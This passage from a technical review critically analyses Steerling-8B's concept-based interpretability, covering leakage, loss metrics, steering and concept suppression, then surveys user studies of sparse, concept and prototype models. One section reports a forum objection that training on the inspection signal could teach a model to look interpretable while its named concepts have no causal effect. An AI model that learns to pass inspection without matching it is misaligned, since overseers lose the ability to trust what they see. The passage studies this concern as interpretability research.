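The concept loss compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the loss uses the probability that it appears at least once:

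$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}\,(1 - k_{c,t})$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for "tenancy law", the probability for the chunk is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.64$.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what remains of $h$ after subtracting the concepts in the labels. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Both losses adjust only the unknown concepts, so they do not change the layers below.

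The language modelling loss can still cause leakage by pushing extra information into a named concept's value. Madsen and colleagues use teacher forcing to reduce this. At first, training replaces all the predicted concept values with the true labels before the model computes its token scores. By the middle of pretraining, it does so only half the time. In Koh and colleagues' terms, training starts independent and gradually becomes more like joint training.

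In a small experiment, keeping some teacher forcing during pretraining improved "known concept alignment". To measure this, the researchers listed the tokens that each concept's vector favours most and had Mistral-Small rate, from 1 to 5, how well they match the concept's name. Alignment stalled at about 2.6 when teacher forcing fell to zero during pretraining, but reached about 3.7 when it stayed at one half.

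Mid-training reduces teacher forcing to zero, because there are no true labels when people use the model. This protection against leakage therefore ends before training is finished. The amount of leakage in Steerling-8B is unknown, because Madsen and colleagues do not test for it as Margeloiu and colleagues did, by comparing predictions from a concept's learned value with predictions from its true value.

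### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular type of explanation, if its training ensures both causal and semantic faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires nativeness (the variables are part of the computation), agreement (the explanation predicts the effect of a change) and validity (training has prepared the model for that change). Semantic faithfulness requires interpretation (the descriptions are accurate) and coverage (the variables account for enough of the prediction).

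The concept module is meant to provide nativeness and agreement by design. Agreement holds exactly for changes to the sum, as long as the remainder stays fixed. If the model recalculated the remainder after a change, the new remainder would cancel that change.

The blanks help with validity when people ask which words in a prompt mattered. To answer this, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients, a method that moves each word's vector step by step from a baseline to its real value and adds up the effects on the output. The usual baselines, such as a vector of zeros, are inputs that a model was never trained to treat as missing words. Steerling-8B's baseline is a blank, which appeared throughout its training. The steps between a blank and a real word are still mixtures that never occur in text, so their validity is less certain.

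Interpretation and coverage depend on what the model has learned, so they have to be measured. The people in the label study and the judge of concept alignment assessed only known concepts, while the coverage score also includes unknown concepts, which had no descriptions during training.

### Training with and without concepts

To measure how much the concepts reduce performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models: left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss, $L^*$. They then fitted a power law, $L^* \propto C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation.

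| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

With these exponents, doubling the computation lowers a diffusion model's loss by about 3.6% without concepts and 4.9% with them. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% at 8 billion parameters. The smallest concept models do especially badly, which makes the later improvement look steeper even though concepts do not really make training more efficient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the penalty for interpretability is small and stays fixed as models grow.

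The evidence on the performance penalty from concept constraints covers a narrower range of training compute than the Steerling-8B paper suggests. The paper describes its experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the models without concepts used between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 17. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, roughly 250 times as much as the largest of the small concept models. Nobody trained an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts for comparison, so the penalty at that size is an extrapolation.

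The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. A formula that allows for a minimum achievable loss predicted 2.61, and the measured loss was 2.72. This gap of 0.11 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability about 10% lower than predicted. The simpler power law predicted 2.25. Such predictions help in planning a training run, but they do not show what the loss would have been without concepts.

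The four measures of interpretability also improved with more computation in the small models. At a fixed budget, larger models had better concept and independence losses, while training on more text mainly improved alignment, so no single size was best on every measure. Ismail and colleagues found that, with the earlier version of the module, the ability to detect concepts stayed about the same as models grew. They used a different measure, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

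### Benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues compared the mid-trained model with other open models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the compute multiples from their shorter summary.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
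| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B beat two models that used about twice as much compute. LLaDA, which also used about twice as much, scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. It is probably the most relevant comparison because both are diffusion models. All of these models are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

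The gap was larger after both models had been trained to follow instructions. On six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7%.

These comparisons cannot show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues identified two other problems with Steerling-8B's pretraining. The corpus contained little mathematics and code, and in the later part of training, more than half the tokens were blank, which left the model little context to learn from. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to 29.8% by the end of pretraining and recovered to 46.4% in mid-training, which corrected both problems.

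### How much of a prediction has a name

The next table shows the four measures of interpretability after each training stage. Lower is better for the two losses, and higher is better for the other two.

| After | Concept loss | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Known concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.002 | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| Mid-training | 0.002 | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
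| Instruction training | 0.002 | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution is the main evidence that predictions depend on concepts. If the known concepts add $s_1$ to a token's score, the unknown ones $s_2$ and the remainder $s_3$, the measure is

$$\frac{|s_1| + |s_2|}{|s_1| + |s_2| + |s_3|}$$

In the "lease" example, the known concepts contribute 3.1 in total, the unknown concepts 0.8 and the remainder 0.1, so the measure is 3.9/4.0, or 0.975. If the known concepts contributed 0.8 and the unknown ones 3.1, it would still be 0.975. A value of 0.876 therefore does not mean that known concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction.

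Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named concepts. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also combines named and unknown concepts in its figure of over 84%. The unknown concepts may well account for much of the concept contribution, because the reconstruction loss trains them to represent everything the labels leave out. A model with useless named concepts could therefore still have a high concept contribution. In one of the small experiments, storing the unknown concepts' vectors in a more compact form lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the measure does depend on them.

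The formula ignores signs, so large contributions raise the measure even when they cancel out. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, concept contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, but the final score is just 1, the same as the remainder's contribution.

Guide Labs also removed the remainder from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the remainder matters little, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on named versus unnamed concepts. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would show how well the model performs with the named ones alone. The weights are public, so outside researchers could run this test.

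Some of the unknown concepts can be given names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines the tokens each one favours and identifies concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken characters. Known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's vectors, and unknown ones between 0.20 and 0.30, but a language model rated the two groups as similarly clear. The names are post-hoc descriptions, like those of the prototypes in PRISM, and nothing in training ties the concepts to them.

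### A concept loss no better than a constant guess

The concept loss of 0.002 looks like nearly perfect detection, but it is an average over 33,732 labels, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. Suppose a chunk has $r$ of the $n$ labels, and the model ignores the text and gives every label the same probability, $p = r/n$. Its average loss is

$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Madsen and colleagues' counts of labelled chunks imply about 4.2 concepts per chunk for the labels derived from tags and 8.3 for those the third-stage network predicts. The constant guess has a loss of 0.0012 with 4.2 concepts and 0.0023 with 8.3, and Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 lies between the two. A guess based on how common each concept is would have a lower loss than the constant guess, without reading the text. The reported loss is therefore not evidence that the model detects concepts.

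The release post reports a more informative result: Steerling-8B detected known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. But if the company pooled all concepts to calculate the AUC, a model could score well above 50% just by giving common concepts higher probabilities.

With so many labels, even a high AUC allows many errors. An AUC of 96.2% means that, on average, 3.8% of the absent concepts rank above one that is present. If the ranking is within a chunk, that is about 1,300 concepts. From mid-training on, the model uses only the 32 known concepts with the highest values at each position, so it may often leave out concepts that are present. However, a few very badly ranked concepts could account for the average, and some of the "absent" concepts may be present but unlabeled. Precision and recall for the 32 concepts would measure these errors more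 directly.

The known concept alignment score of 3.77 out of 5 is more encouraging. It shows that the vector for "tenancy law" tends to favour words about tenancy, but not that the concept becomes active only when the text is about tenancy.

### Shared information between known and unknown parts

The independence loss has the same weakness as concept whitening, because parts can be uncorrelated and still share information. The unknown part may therefore reveal whether a known concept is active. If a user sets that concept to zero, the unknown part's contribution to the score stays the same.

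Madsen and colleagues argue that a lack of correlation is exactly what they need, since the final step only adds contributions together. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid counting the same linear pattern twice, but a lack of correlation does not guarantee that suppressing a named concept removes all information about it.

The model does not fully remove correlation either. The independence loss was close to zero for most of pretraining but rose sharply in the last third. Mid-training reduced it by 19%, and instruction training then raised it to 2.863, its highest value in the table.

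### Steering the model

If a concept's vector represents the concept it is named after, adding the vector should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues add it to the hidden state at every blank position, in a chosen layer and every layer after it. They adjust the strength for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same across concepts.

Steering the model by adding concepts did not work reliably after pretraining. About a third of the concepts that Madsen and colleagues tested never became active, however strongly they added them. They concluded that training had not prepared the model for such changes, so it did not yet meet their own validity condition for steering.

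During mid-training, they therefore added four short phases in which they injected concepts into the model. One loss trained it to recognise the injected concept, and another trained it to give a higher probability to words typical of that concept.

In the steering test, Mistral-Small rated how clearly the steered text expressed the concept and how well written it was, each from 0 to 2. The table gives averages for 72 concepts. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either one is low.

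| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly changes what the model writes about, but describing the concept in the prompt worked about as well overall and produced much better text. Madsen and colleagues report prompting results only for the pretrained model, and the mid-trained model might have done even better with prompting.

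In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran a larger test for Guide Labs, using 20 prompts for each of 100 concepts. Steering raised the concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

These results show that the concept vectors affect the output, but they do not test the exact sum. Steering changes layers below the concept module, and the effect then passes through further nonlinear layers, so one cannot calculate the result in advance by adding up contributions, as one can when changing a value inside the module.

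Suppressing a concept is more complicated than subtracting its vector. In the "lease" example, the vector for "formal tone" lowers the score of "lease", so subtracting it would make "lease" more likely. Madsen and colleagues found that such side effects could fill the text with unrelated words. They therefore subtract only the positive effects of a concept $c$ on each token's score:

$$\ell_y \leftarrow \ell_y - s\,\max(0,\ a_{c,y})$$

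Here $s$ is the strength and $a_{c,y}$ is the effect of the concept's vector on token $y$. They combine this with a negative injection into the layers below. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs demonstrates a possible use by tracing harmful text, such as instructions for making explosives, to particular concepts and suppressing those concepts.

### Interpretable or only trained to look it

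A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concept loss is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to pass the inspection without changing what it does. The post suggests that Steerling-8B might look interpretable while its named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

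Guide Labs answers this indirectly in its publications. In the release post, it argues that editing a concept changes the path that produces the output rather than a side channel, because most of the prediction passes through the concept module. Madsen and colleagues also recognise that the design could fail if the named concepts leak, or if the remainder accounts for most of the prediction and so makes the exact sum meaningless. The concept labels, teacher forcing and the penalties on the remainder are meant to prevent this.

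The answer deals with part of the objection, since the steering results are good evidence that at least some named concepts have causal effects. They do not show that these concepts normally account for much of a prediction, or that their values match their names. The figure for how much of a prediction passes through the module does not give the named concepts' share, because it also includes the unknown concepts. The objection would be much weaker if Guide Labs published that share and a test for leakage.

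All the measurements described here come from the company itself. Classmethod's developer ran the model on a desktop computer built for AI, which confirms that outsiders can use it but is not a formal evaluation of its concepts.

### What the explanation leaves out

Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. At the launch, a Hacker News user called adebayoj wrote that the model could identify the training chunk that "led to the output". In the technical report, Madsen and colleagues claim only that the method finds passages with similar representations, and they say explicitly that it does not show which passages caused the output.

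The concepts explain only the last step of the computation. Before that step, 32 ordinary transformer layers determine which concepts are active. Most of the concepts are topics. If the model answers an algebra problem and "linear equations" contributes strongly to its answer, the user learns that the model drew on that topic, but not how it calculated the answer or why it made any mistake.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model as a whole is not transparent, and limit their claim to specific types of explanation. Weight-sparse transformers are designed to make the lower layers readable, but those built so far are much smaller.

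## User studies: what sparse models and concepts do for people

A constraint can help users predict the model's output, make better decisions with its help, notice more of its mistakes, or trust it more appropriately. User studies show that the same constraint can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

### Pricing apartments with two features or eight

The largest test of sparsity used simple linear models instead of neural networks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features, much as a sparse final layer does. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. Some people saw the weights, such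 as $350,000 per bathroom, and others did not. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, and everyone saw all eight features of each one, so the groups differed almost entirely in how much of the model they could see and how many features it used.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model to help them. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights, although this comparison was not planned in advance. Wong and colleagues similarly found that people could better predict what image classifiers would do when their final layers were sparse.

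Being able to predict the model's output did not lead to better decisions. For ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. They would have done better on average by adopting the model's predictions.

The study used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the model's weights corrected this overestimate less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave similar results.

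### Why visible weights made a mistake harder to see

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then measure how far each person moved towards its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The two-feature model with visible weights again had no more influence on people's estimates than the eight-feature black box. But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who didn't.

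One explanation is that the weights drew attention away from the apartment, and that making an estimate first prevented this. The fourth experiment tested this on 800 people by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the weights made smaller corrections than those who did not, but there was no significant difference among people who had been warned. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the warning also pointed people to the source of the mistake, whether or not they saw the weights.

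Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases and hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them. They do not conclude that readable models are useless. They had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would overprice, so seeing the weights did help people looking for faults before the model was in use. The experiments covered only one task and only laypeople, who may have distrusted a model that ignored six of the eight facts in front of them.

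### No comparable test of monotonic networks

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with monotonic networks. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez base their case for MonoNet's interpretability on an analogy with linear models, not on a test with users. Outside neural networks, medical experts were on average more willing to use learned rules when the learning method had obeyed monotonicity constraints, and those rules were at least as accurate as the others. The experts' willingness to use the rules doesn't show that they would use them well.

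In the apartment study, the eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which compensated for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this weight confused some participants or looked like an error. A monotonicity constraint would have ruled it out, but would not have prevented the mistake about bathrooms, because the direction of that effect was reasonable and only its size was wrong.

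### How many concepts people can check

People who use a concept explanation also have to judge whether each concept is in the picture. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 people and photographs of scenes. Three groups saw explanations that scored four possible scenes by adding up 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts, as a bottleneck with a linear predictor does. Participants marked the concepts they could see, and the interface calculated the scores. Participants then said which scene the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

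| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | n/a | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene matched the model's prediction. Guessing would give 25%. Marking every concept correctly would give 100%, because the researchers used only pictures for which the true concepts led to the model's prediction. The shortfall therefore came from people's mistakes in recognising concepts. The concept groups did hardly better than people who had looked at examples for less time.

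Of the participants, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. This limit is based mainly on preference and effort, since people identified the model's prediction about equally well with 8 and 32 concepts, and no group did this task with more than 32.

Many concept models exceed the limit. Koh and colleagues' bird model, for example, uses 112 concepts, though VLG-CBM can work with about five per species. Steerling-8B uses up to 32 named concepts per token, but the tests with people covered only the concepts' names, not whether the concepts help people use the model.

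### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

Bogani and colleagues gave their concept bottleneck models only six concepts, partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' results. They ran two studies. After exclusions, the first had 363 participants, who sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The second had 342, who distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, with concepts such as "white throat" and "striped chest".

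All participants classified ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten, so a person who always adopted its answer would score 80%. One group had no support, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third also saw which concepts the model had detected. The fourth could switch these concepts on or off and see whether the answer changed.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "About" marks figures calculated from the rounded averages, which could be off by four or five points.

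| Task and items | No support | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts can be changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows, all | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Sparrows, model right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |
| Sparrows, model wrong | about 69 | about 55 | about 50 | 60 |

With emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but not significantly different from one another. With sparrows, only the two groups given concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. The difference of three or four points between these two groups and the group given only a label was not significant, so the result does not establish that concepts are better than a label alone.

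The two tasks differed more in whether concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes. On misclassified emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). On misclassified sparrows, people who saw the concepts seem to have done worse than people without any support, although this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The benefit in the sparrow task came from people following the model more often when it was right.

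Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to recognise, as with the sparrows. That may be true of overall accuracy but not of catching errors. People who have seen many fraudulent emails can judge for themselves whether the model has missed something, while people who have just learned about two sparrows have little knowledge of their own to check the model against.

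Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the participants from the sparrow results, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained may have been unusually attentive, which would make the support look less useful than it was. Limiting the analysis to the first 400 people, whom the researchers had assigned entirely at random, did not change the results.

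### People who changed the concepts

Koh and colleagues' simulated experts corrected every concept they were asked about, but real users corrected far fewer. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. In the email task, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so in either task.

More corrections could have helped a great deal with the sparrows. The model identified all 59 test birds correctly when given the dataset's true concept values, which are the same for every bird of a species.

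Leaving out the people who never changed a concept raised the sparrow group's accuracy from 83% to 86%. The 86% was significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049), but not significantly higher than the 82% for people who saw concepts they could not change. Participants were also right more often on birds where they changed a concept (88%) than on the others (79%). With emails, changing concepts made no significant difference.

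People who chose to use the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the non-users did not bring a comparable improvement in the email task. Their regressions weaken this argument, because leaving out the non-users still raised the odds of a right answer in the email task, where changing concepts did not help. The odds rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those with no support for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for sparrows. The label-only group also still included its least motivated members. A fairer test would require some randomly chosen people to check every concept.

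### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) also let people change concepts, but with much smaller groups. In one study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from ten pictures each. They were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. Every participant had the model's help, so the study cannot show whether that help improved their diagnoses.

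In the other study, 104 people in eight groups played blackjack with advice from a model. With the more accurate of two models, players who saw both its advice and its concepts, such as the total value of their cards, chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only its advice. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Furby and colleagues report a significant benefit from concepts (p = 0.042), but they used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

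Changing concepts did not significantly improve players' accuracy. It often made the concept values more accurate without making the model's answers more accurate, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Koh and colleagues obtained better results with simulated corrections. However, Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the 243 changes in blackjack as adjustments rather than clear corrections, and players often moved a value and then moved it back. Many players were probably exploring how the model worked, so the model's accuracy after a change is a poor measure of how well people can correct it.

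### Prototypes for right and wrong answers

People who use a prototype network have to judge resemblances instead of concepts. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on the CUB birds, with 50 people in each study. The four were ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, which arranges comparisons with prototypes in a decision tree; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the picture; and GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the regions that mattered to an ordinary network.

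In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four species, without the species' names, and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the results in percent. The last column covers only pictures the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked |
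|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but people still believed more than half of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that ProtoPNet shows the best matches it can find for any species, so a wrong prediction also comes with pairs of similar-looking patches. GradCAM's users were best at picking the correct species, even though its explanations are post-hoc. The networks and interfaces differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it does not support the idea that built-in explanations are easier to use.

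Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees does not explain ProtoTree's poor result. Their ratings of how similar two patches looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either, but their p-values imply only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. These results extend Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism that the network's similarity scores can differ from people's judgments.

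*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely. It also objects that HIVE departs from the model's procedure by hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by class. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. The scores and weights would have let users work out which species ProtoPNet would choose, but not whether that choice was correct.

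### Trust in words and in behaviour

Participants in studies by Kim and colleagues said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. But in the same studies, explanations often failed to reveal mistakes, and participants rated their understanding of the method lower after learning how well they had done.

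People's stated trust in a model does not always match how closely they follow it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in reported confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

Concepts had little effect on trust in Bogani and colleagues' studies. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups with support. People who had changed at least one concept agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice (median 3.5 versus 4 for emails and 4 versus 5 for sparrows, on a scale from 1 to 7). This was the only one of eight questions with a significant difference, and the people who chose to change concepts may have been more sceptical from the start.

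Seeing the model's concept errors may explain some of this loss of trust. In an exploratory analysis of sparrows that the model had identified correctly, people who could only look at the concepts seemed more likely to reject its answer when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could change the concepts showed no such tendency. The two patterns differed significantly (p = 0.042), although neither was significant on its own. Lower trust could lead people to reject correct answers like these, though it is not necessarily bad, since the model was wrong on one item in five.

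Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. The dermatology experts agreed with its first answer on 65.6% of the pictures for which they changed a concept and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts brought people's trust closer to the model's 70% accuracy. But the experts probably changed concepts when they already doubted the answer. In blackjack, people who changed concepts agreed with the model more often without being significantly more accurate, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of too much trust.

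They also asked the blackjack players to rate the quality of the explanations on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. Players who saw the accurate model's concepts gave the highest average rating, 0.78. Players who saw only that model's advice, with no explanation, gave an average rating of 0.74.
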